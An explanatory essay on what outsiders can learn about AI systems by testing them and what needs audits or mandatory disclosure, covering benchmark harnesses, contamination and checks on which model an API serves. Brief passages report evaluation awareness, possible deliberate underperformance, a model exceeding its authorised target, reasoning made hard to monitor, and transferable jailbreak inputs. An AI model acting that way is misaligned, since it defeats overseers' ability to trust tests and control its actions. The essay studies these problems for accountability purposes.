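# Which properties of AI systems outsiders can observe, and which need mandatory disclosure

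## What outsiders can see, and three ways to find out the rest

A small number of companies make large AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants. Each company gathers training data, trains a model on it, tests the model and runs it on servers that answer customers' requests. The company has records of all this, but outsiders see only the answers and whatever the company publishes, either by choice or because the law requires it.

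An outsider is anyone, such as a user, researcher, journalist or competitor, who neither works for the developer nor has special access from it. Outsiders often need to know more than the company tells them. A firm that builds a product on a model needs to know whether the provider has swapped it for a cheaper one. A novelist may want to know whether the developer copied her books, and whether it had permission. Anyone can settle some of these questions by querying the system, but no set of queries can settle the others.

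### One test, three classes

Take two systems that differ in one property and are otherwise alike. Could they give an outsider the same answers?

Outsiders can observe some properties of an AI system by using it. To find out whether a chatbot refuses a particular request, for example, an outsider can type the request and read the reply. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a system may refuse a request once and grant it an hour later. The outsider therefore has to ask many times and report how often it refuses. The finding also covers only the requests the outsider tried.

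Model version is harder to determine from outside. Two versions of the same model may give identical answers to a single question, such as what the capital of France is, but over thousands of questions their phrasing and mistakes usually differ. An outsider who has a reference sample, meaning answers known to come from the claimed version, can compare it with the system's answers and estimate whether the versions match. Such a property is inferable because it leaves statistical traces, though the conclusion has an error rate that the outsider may or may not know.

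Consent for training data fails the test completely. Suppose that two developers train on the same file of a million books, with the same code and the same settings. One bought licences. The other took the books from a pirate site. The two models are identical, number for number, and so are their answers to every possible question. The difference lies in a set of contracts. Consent is therefore a hidden property. (Whether a given book was in the file at all is a separate matter, and an inferable one: researchers estimate it from the model's behaviour, a technique called membership inference.)

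The provider also adds a serving configuration to the trained model that customers query. This configuration includes standing instructions, filters, rules that route some requests to another model, and other safeguards. An outsider who sees a refusal cannot tell which part produced it. Some safeguards, such as the unannounced limits in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, make an answer worse without notice instead of producing a refusal, so the user sees only a mediocre answer.

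A property's class depends on who is looking. An engineer with access to the servers can read the model version directly, while a customer has to infer it. Consent is hidden even from an examiner who has the complete model, because licensed and pirated copies are identical, but it isn't hidden from someone who can read the contracts.

New methods can also change a property's class, by letting outsiders demonstrate a weakness that was practically invisible to them before. Some inputs that unlock forbidden answers look like gibberish, and a person guessing at a keyboard would almost never find them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers computed such inputs on a freely downloadable model, whose internals they could inspect, and found that many also worked on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

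### What each level of access adds

Casper and colleagues take their terms from software testing and add two of their own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box". In the table, weights are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and activations are the values the model computes from them as it processes an input.

| Level of access | What the examiner gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
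| Black-box | Answers to inputs of the examiner's choice | Test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks carried over from another model |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any process on the model without copying its weights | Computed attacks, further training, study of activations |
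| White-box | Weights, activations and everything else inside the model | All of the above, and copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, deployment details, internal test results | Checks on how the developer built the system and from what |

The last row describes a different kind of access from the rows above it, rather than a higher level of the same kind. A white-box examiner can inspect the model's internals and still know nothing about the licences, while an examiner with every contract and memo but no way to query the system can't tell whether it refuses a request.

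White-box access matters most when an auditor wants to show that something does not happen. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor can only try many conversations and look for flattery. An auditor who can read the activations can also check whether they contain any trace of the user's politics. If a classifier cannot predict from the activations whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model has no basis for this kind of flattery. That would be stronger evidence than many conversations without flattery, though Casper and colleagues concede that the methods for reading activations were imperfect when they wrote the paper.

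Black-box access still belongs in every serious audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum because the answers are concrete evidence about the specific system under examination. Black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to behaviour in practice only if the auditor queries the same serving configuration as customers do, so the paper's claim that they are always guaranteed to be faithful is too strong. A developer who knows the test can also alter the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault, as Casper and colleagues point out.

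### Testing, audit access and mandatory disclosure

Outsiders have three routes to the facts, and each asks them to trust somebody different.

Testing means querying a system with the access that any customer has. The tester must pay for the queries and have the skill to design them, but does not need the developer's agreement. The tester sees the answers directly, but has to assume that the provider serves everyone else the same system.

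Audit access gives a chosen examiner more than a customer gets, which may include weights, training data, documents or staff, so it can reveal hidden properties. The developer has to spend staff time and runs the risk that its model or trade secrets leak. Casper and colleagues think that risk is manageable, because auditors could run their tests through a restricted interface that never releases the weights, or work on the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements. They cite the precedent of nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors for on-site visits. But as far as the public knew in January 2024, outside audits of the leading systems had been black-box, and they argue that without a legal duty developers have strong reasons to keep audits that way. The public also has to trust the auditor, who often publishes a conclusion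 without the evidence, and the developer, who decides what to hand over. A weak audit can do harm by giving people confidence in a system that nobody has properly examined.

Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to give stated information to the public or to a regulator. California and the European Union, for example, now require summaries of training data. Such a duty applies to every developer it covers, including those that would never let an auditor in. It also creates paperwork, and companies object that it will expose trade secrets or help people game the system. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) accept that these objections are sometimes sound but argue that regulators should not take them at face value, because companies can also use them to hide bias or poor work. They propose varying disclosure by audience, so that regulators can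 see information that is withheld from competitors. They would first require error rates, which reveal few secrets, and then require more information where the errors look suspicious. This approach suits a system that sorts loan applicants better than a general chatbot, which does not make a single type of decision whose errors can be counted.

With mandatory disclosure, outsiders have to trust the developer's statement and the regulator's readiness to check it. The law makes a false statement about a hidden property riskier for the developer, but no easier for outsiders to detect.

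### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists studied this problem long before AI. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restates a distinction he drew in 1970. Buyers can judge search qualities, such as the style of a dress, before they pay. They can judge experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only afterwards. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after the purchase. Car repair is the usual example. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, explain that the customer can tell whether the repair was sufficient, because the car runs, but not whether it was necessary.

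In their account, this is worse when the seller knows more than the buyer and both diagnoses the problem and sells the cure. In one of several studies they report, the general population of the Swiss canton of Ticino had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives did. That comparison is only suggestive, because doctors may differ from other patients in other ways. A field experiment in Athens gives clearer evidence. Taxi drivers there took passengers who seemed not to know the city on significantly longer detours.

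An AI system has qualities of all three kinds. Price is a search quality. How well a model handles a company's own documents is an experience quality, which the company discovers within a few weeks of use. Consent for training data is a credence quality, because a customer learns nothing about it even after years of use. These kinds don't correspond exactly to the three classes of property, because Nelson classifies qualities by when the buyer finds out, while the test above depends on whether the model's answers would differ at all. But a hidden property is always a credence quality for a customer who has only the answers. The bundling also has a counterpart in AI, since the company that sells a model generally also runs the safety tests on it and writes up the results in a report known as a system card.

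The distinction matters because the prospect of repeat business encourages sellers to maintain only the qualities that buyers can judge after purchase. Buyers of bad tuna change brands, but competition alone will not help buyers who never learn that they were cheated. Chiu and Karni's model of two competing repair shops has no equilibrium without fraud, though they warn that it is not a general model of such markets. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) identify conditions under which competition removes fraud, one of which is that customers can verify which service they received.

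### Would companies disclose without being forced?

There is a well-known argument that they would, and that disclosure laws are therefore largely unnecessary. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of it, separately, in 1981. It needs five premises:

1. The seller knows the quality of its product, and buyers know that it knows.
2. Disclosure costs the seller nothing.
3. The seller may stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can check what it claims or a court will punish a falsehood.
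4. Buyers agree on what counts as better.
5. Buyers notice silence and assume the worst.

Suppose five sellers have products worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If all stay silent, buyers pay the average, 60. The sellers at 80 and 100 then gain by proving what their products are worth. Buyers now know that the remaining products are worth 20, 40 or 60, and offer 40, so the seller at 60 proves its product's worth too. Buyers then offer 30 for the last two, and the seller at 40 does the same. Only the seller at 20 is still silent, so buyers can infer that its product is worth 20.

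If AI companies behaved like this, nearly all of them would publish nearly everything. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) can be used to check whether they do. Since 2023 the index has scored developers on 100 indicators, giving one point for each piece of information a company adequately discloses. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40.69. IBM scored 95, and Midjourney and xAI each scored 14.

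Companies disclosed much more about some subjects than others. Twelve of the 13 published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four published tests of the models' risks when they released them. On average, companies earned 69% of the available points for matters of release, such as terms of use and change logs, 31% for how they acquired their training data, and 15% for the properties of that data, such as its size and languages. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model, so readers cannot tell whether the model worked out the answers or had memorized them.

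Companies disclose good news, much as the argument predicts, but they are not punished for silence. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored at most 3 of the 34 points for data, computing power and the other resources that go into a model. The same paper describes OpenAI as the world's most valuable private company and Anthropic as one of the fastest-growing technology companies in history. Either customers do not assume the worst, or they do not much care about these properties. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions than other customers. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency. IBM earned all 34 of the resource points, which shows that a company can disclose this information and stay in business.

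The average score also fell from 58 in 2024, but the two years are hard to compare because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the scorers had deliberately made the scoring stricter. Participation is better evidence of a retreat from transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, despite its high score.

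Buyers may never see even published information. For the six companies that sent no report, the researchers searched public documents and also used an AI agent. On average, the agent found information on 13 indicators per company that the human team had missed. If specialists miss that much, ordinary customers will hardly notice which facts are absent, and the fifth premise requires them to notice.

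### When nobody can check, and when somebody will sue

The third premise fails for hidden properties. According to Nelson, buyers can believe a claim they cannot test before purchase in only two cases: when believing it does not raise the seller's profit from first-time sales, or when the seller can make it true at no cost. Buyers can believe that "Pepto-Bismol is a remedy for upset stomachs" because a maker that attracts people with upset stomachs may as well sell them a stomach remedy. They learn nothing from the claim that it is the most soothing remedy, since the makers of the least soothing one would say the same.

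The claim "we trained only on licensed data" may well win customers, and making it true could be very expensive, but it meets neither condition. An honest developer and a dishonest one can publish the same sentence, so the honest one gains little by publishing it, and the chain of disclosures never starts. The index does not solve this problem, because its scorers compare a company's statements with written criteria and do not inspect the data.

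The second premise fails when disclosure can lead to lawsuits. If disclosure brings an expected legal bill of 25 in the five-seller example, the seller at 100 still discloses. So does the seller at 80, which keeps 55 by disclosing and would earn 50 by staying silent. The seller at 60 would keep 35 by disclosing and earns 40 by staying silent, so it stays silent, as do the two sellers below it. Buyers cannot tell these three sellers apart.

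The expected legal cost of disclosing training data may be large. Anthropic settled one copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues cite copyright litigation as a reason companies don't disclose their data, and suggest that companies also withhold information about risks because it could help a plaintiff. The fourth premise also fails, because buyers are no longer the only audience. Disclosing that a model was trained on a huge library of recent books may be good news for a customer who wants a capable model, but it also gives the books' writers evidence they could use in court.

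A voluntary system therefore works worst for hidden properties, and above all where the hidden fact is one that somebody could sue over.

### What a clean test result proves

An outsider can test a system even when the company discloses nothing about it. Often the test finds no problem, as when a tester sends 300 requests and sees no harmful answer. Statisticians use the rule of three to interpret such a result. If an event does not occur in n independent trials, then with 95% confidence its true rate is below about 3/n.

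If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, n trials would produce no events less than 5% of the time.

If 300 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%. If 3,000 trials produce none, it is probably below 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 failures a day in a service that answers a million requests daily.

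The rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the use that matters. Three thousand rewordings of one request are not 3,000 independent trials, and a random sample of ordinary requests is weak evidence of how the system will respond to people who are trying to make it fail. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without added assumptions, and independence and resemblance are two such assumptions.

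A third is that the tester would recognise the event on sight. If a tester recognises only a fraction r of failures, recognised failures occur at a rate of r × p. A run with no recognised failures then bounds r × p at 3/n, so the bound on p is 3/(n × r). A tester who recognises one failure in ten needs ten times as many trials for the same assurance.

The value of r is close to 1 for a refusal, because anyone can recognize one, but it may be close to zero for a safeguard that gives certain users slightly worse computer code, because the tester has no better version to compare it with. At r = 0 the formula gives no bound, so even after a million clean trials the true rate could be anything from 0% to 100% of requests.

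## GPT-6 Astra's two scores on one capability test

Outsiders can observe a released model's capabilities better than any of its other properties. They can give it tasks and count how many it completes, and the developer cannot hide a failure from a customer who sees it happen. Researchers test models systematically with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Even so, two correct scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ widely.

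On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. The same day, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks, published two scores for the model on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with one piece of connecting software, the Standard harness, and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter harness.

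### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark made up of small turn-based video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the aim and has to discover both by trying things. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols to keep general knowledge from helping. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level without having seen it before.

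The score rewards finishing levels in few actions. If people typically finish a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, it scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more than early ones. A score of 62.7% therefore does not mean that Astra finished 62.7% of the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%.

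Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, and both of Astra's scores come from those. It reserves a further 55 for a competition.

### What the harness changed

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It determines what the model receives at each turn, such as the current picture, a record of earlier moves, the model's own notes and any tools. The same model can perform very differently in two harnesses.

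The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it loses its private reasoning, the text it generates before answering, between requests. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for long tasks. For Astra, these features keep the private reasoning available between requests and condense the conversation when it grows too long, a process called compaction.

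OpenAI had raised this difference in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reports that in the official harness, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game afresh at every move, and also lost the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both settings switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran that comparison itself, but ARC Prize then found a larger effect on Astra. The table gives ARC Prize's results at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works before it answers, with costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

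| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

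ARC Prize's testing policy calls for a single run at each setting, so small differences between rows mean little. Chance may also explain why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between the harnesses, which is at least 35 points in every row. In the bottom row, reasoning effort was set to none, so there should have been little private reasoning to preserve. Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, so preserved reasoning is probably not the whole explanation of the gap.

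### Which score to use

A buyer comparing Astra with other models needs the Standard score, because ARC Prize tested the others in the same way. Astra's 62.7% is a very large improvement on Sol's 7.8% and the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A programmer planning to build on Astra with OpenAI's recommended settings will learn more from the 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that those settings are documented and open to any developer.

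The results table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%. A footnote discloses that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness but doesn't mention that the other two models ran without it. The Next Web acknowledges that its launch coverage repeated the comparison. It also reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level, so 30.2% is a poor guide to what Opus 5 can do with a harness.

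ARC Prize originally planned to keep harness results off its official leaderboard, which was reasonable because a harness can contain its designer's solution to the puzzle. It cited Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built, but 0% on another game either way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet later ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. His rule seems better, since a test without those settings can understate what customers will get. ARC Prize now publishes both results, with labels.

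Neither score measures general intelligence. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person does. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most work. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many kinds of task, OpenAI reports scores of 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol.

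ARC Prize published everything a reader needs to reconcile Astra's two scores. Other scores have depended on facts that only the developer knew.

### Which version the company tested, and how many it tried

LMArena is a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models with a place near the top of LMArena's ranking. An experimental version tuned for conversation, which Meta had not released, had earned that place. BusinessGhana reported that month that Meta had admitted that the ranked version differed from the released one. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun later said that the company had "fudged" the results. Outsiders could test the released version because Meta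 had made it available for download. LMArena put it to the same vote, and it ranked far lower.

A retest of this kind shows that the advertised score does not fit the released model, but not how many other versions the company tried. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before it launched Llama 4. Companies could test several variants and publish only the score they liked. LMArena disputed the paper's conclusions, but a simple example shows the statistical problem. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high by luck. Real variants differ in quality, so choosing the best one also brings a real gain. To separate that gain from luck, a reader would need to know how many variants there were or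 see the chosen variant scored again using only new votes.

OpenAI chose among settings in a milder way. Its announcement states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Forlini reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which is ARC Prize's figure for maximum effort. The published page gives the higher figure, which Astra reached at high effort. Most likely, OpenAI picked the best of the six rows. That adds 1.3 points here, but it could add much more on a benchmark with noisier results.

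Sometimes customers can't use the version of a model that was tested. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The released model refuses such work, but OpenAI ran the test without its safeguards. If OpenAI had not disclosed this, a customer who met a refusal could not have told whether the model's underlying ability was strong or weak.

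### Whether the model had seen the questions

A model may score well on a test without having the ability it measures if the test items were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. *SWE-bench Verified*, for years a standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 real bugs in public software projects. A developer that collects public code from the internet to train a model may therefore collect the fixes too.

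OpenAI audited this benchmark and reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. A model that remembers the original repair therefore passes a faulty check that may reject another model's different but correct repair. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured programming ability well. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks benchmarks, rated it "Flawed" in September.

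Testers can write new questions, which may change the results a great deal. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data included the older software flaws in ExploitBench, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, and Sol's from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. But anyone who had seen only the 100% score would have expected Astra to do much better on new flaws.

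Secret questions also help, but keeping them secret depends partly on trusting the developer. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send its semi-private games to the developer's servers. It requires the developer to agree not to keep them, but outsiders cannot verify that the developer complies. ARC Prize also checks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private games. The expected gap is unclear, because its 2026 paper describes the public games as easier and its testing policy describes them as harder.

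Keeping a test secret also doesn't prevent a developer from training on imitations. A model can generate new puzzles in the style of a benchmark, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened, by design or by accident, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. The evidence is suggestive. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as a grid of numbers, with no mention of ARC and no key to the colours, yet its reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. Its training data evidently included ARC material, though that doesn't show that Google deliberately targeted the test. Membership inference may detect copied questions, but it can miss imitations because they need not share any text with the real ones.

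A developer may also have ties to the benchmark. When OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored below 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told its maker, Epoch AI, to keep this quiet until the day of the demonstration. The funding doesn't prove that the score was wrong, but readers would have wanted to know about it and could not have learned of it by querying o3.

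### Whether the model behaves differently in a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Researchers look for it in a model's written reasoning, where the model may remark that a situation seems artificial. OpenAI's system card of November 2026, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi believes GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being tested, often without writing it down.

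This is a smaller problem for tests of ability than for tests of conduct. Knowing that a puzzle is a test does not help a model solve it, although a model that can solve it might deliberately underperform. Good conduct is easier to fake than ability. OpenAI reports that in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. This result is reassuring only if Astra would behave the same way on a task it believed was real.

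Developers have limited means of finding out. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring, so a lack of suspicious remarks is weak evidence. Outsiders have even less evidence because they usually see a model's answers but not its private reasoning. They can compare how a model behaves when requests look like tests and when they look ordinary, but they have to guess which requests look ordinary to the model.

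### What a statement with each score would contain

A law could require companies to publish a short statement with every score, and Astra's launch illustrates why that statement should include even basic facts. Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's reported rate of false statements on an internal OpenAI test went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card did not even give the number of test items. With 500 items, a measured rate of 4.2% has a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way, so random variation could account for much of the change. With 5,000 items, the margin is about 0.6 points, and the change would need another explanation.

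The table lists what the statement would have to cover. The right-hand column indicates whether readers would still need each fact if an independent tester repeated the test on the released model.

| Fact in the statement | Would readers still need it after an independent retest? |
|---|---|
| Version and safeguards tested, and whether customers can use that version | No, because the tester uses what customers get |
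| Harness, reasoning effort, tools and cost, for every model in the comparison | No, if the tester publishes its own |
| Number of items and runs, and any change since first publication | No, if the tester publishes its own |
| Number of variants and settings tried, and how the company chose among them | No, if the tester reports every setting it ran |
| Whether training included the test items, or tasks made to resemble them | Yes, although new items rule out copying |
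| Signs that the model recognised the test | Yes |
| Who paid for the benchmark, and who could see its questions and answers | Yes, if the tester uses the same benchmark |

The second row has to cover rival models too. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it compared the model with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113, and that the two models ran at different effort settings. Readers could account for these differences only because someone had disclosed them.

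Retesting could therefore replace roughly the first half of the statement. The law should focus on the rest, particularly training data. The 2025 transparency index found no company that adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and test questions.

Retesting also costs money. At the prices in ARC Prize's table, the twelve runs of Astra cost about $360,000 in total, and the 62.7% run cost more than twice the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's policy. The foundation discloses that it takes donations and computing credits from AI companies, and says that donors have no influence over its tests. An outsider with a smaller budget can run ARC Prize's published software on the public games to check whether a harness makes a difference, but can't reproduce either of Astra's official scores that way.

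## Which model answers an API call

A benchmark score helps a buyer only if the provider serves the model that was tested. Software usually reaches a model through an API (application programming interface), which takes a prompt and returns text. The customer's request names a model and the provider bills for that model, but the customer sees only the text.

The company that sells API access to a model is often not its developer. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so any company with enough hardware can run these open-weight models and sell access to them. The weights of closed models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude, are not public.

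### Why a provider might serve something else

Large models cost more to run than small ones, so a provider that charges by the token (a word or part of a word) can save money by billing for a Llama model with 405 billion weights and answering with one that has 70 billion. It can also quantize the model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory and often runs faster. Quantization may reduce quality very little. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge and an 8-bit version scored 77.8%, a difference few customers would notice.

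Some alterations are innocent, such as when a provider sends overflow traffic to another version at busy times, adds a hidden watermark to the text or sets a sampling option wrongly. Others look like fraud. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open-weight model. Another charged 9% more than the official price of GPT-4o-mini and returned answers that matched a Qwen2.5 model. According to a summary in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), about 45.8% of the endpoints in that study (an endpoint is one model as sold by one provider) failed the fingerprint check. That figure covers unofficial resellers and can't be applied to the large cloud companies.

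### A model equality test, step by step

Outsiders can infer which model an API serves. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a four-step test of whether an endpoint serves the published weights.

1. **Collect a reference sample.** The tester runs the published weights on a trusted machine and saves the answers.
2. **Send the same prompts to the API.** Gao and colleagues mainly used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and asked for a continuation of each. They collected about ten answers per prompt from each source.
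3. **Compute a test statistic.** The tester lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character. Let R be the average agreement between two reference answers, A the average between two API answers, and M the average between one of each. The distance between the samples is D = R + A − 2M. If both sources serve the same model, D is zero on average.
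4. **Set the false-alarm rate.** D will rarely be exactly zero, even for identical models. The tester can therefore pool all the answers, shuffle them into two random groups and recompute D, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the models differ. An honest provider then fails the test about 5% of the time.

A test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, this test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It detected every swap between different model families, but only 75% of swaps between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

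### Eleven of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine providers, covering four Llama models. Each test cost at most 93 cents. They cut the false-alarm rate to 1% and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both reference samples, one at full precision and one at the common 16-bit precision.

The tests flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. If all 31 had matched a reference, about 0.3 flags would have been expected by chance. The flagged endpoints were all four of Perplexity's, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint passed at Azure, Together.ai, Deepinfra and Anyscale. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together.ai and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

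A flag shows a difference but not its cause. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the original model's, which could be due to a different sampling setting or a different model. The difference was still large. By this measure, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. On programming tasks, larger distances were moderately correlated with larger differences in accuracy.

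A pass also doesn't prove that nothing has changed. Together.ai, one of only two providers that disclosed such a change, said it used quantization, yet all its endpoints passed.

### When the provider substitutes only some answers

A dishonest provider can make detection harder by answering most requests with the genuine model. Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers, "A" and "B". The true model answers "A" 60% of the time and the substitute 50%. To separate two rates p and q with 80% power at the 5% level, a tester needs about this many answers from each source:

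n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the formula gives 384, and a slightly more exact version gives about 390.

Suppose the provider substitutes only a tenth of its answers. The endpoint then answers "A" 59% of the time, because 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%. The gap shrinks from ten points to one, and the tester needs about 38,000 answers from each source. Because the gap is squared in the formula, substituting a tenth as many answers takes about a hundred times as many queries to detect. The provider also gives up nine-tenths of the saving, which limits how far it is worth reducing the substitution.

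Cai and colleagues evaluated the equality test by mixing answers from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from their 8-bit quantized versions. When a fifth of the answers came from the quantized model, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, no more often than it raises false alarms. With smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the quantized version. The median detection rate of 77.4% in the original simulations is therefore a poor guide to the chance of catching any particular alteration.

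Other methods did no better with text alone:

- Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style could not tell quantized models from the originals. They were right about 50% of the time, as a coin toss would be.
- Asking the model what it is revealed at most the family and the developer. A provider can change even that with a system prompt such as "You are LLaMA".
- Benchmarks barely separated quantized models from the originals, and a provider can recognise well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model.
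- Exact comparison failed even with random sampling switched off. Over 100 prompts, the answers from API services never exactly matched those from a local copy, probably because hardware and software introduce small numerical differences.

Cai and colleagues found a stronger signal in the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, which change measurably when the weights change. But the provider decides whether to reveal them. Of the 11 providers they surveyed in March 2025, four revealed none and the rest revealed only a few per token.

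### Tests that resemble ordinary use

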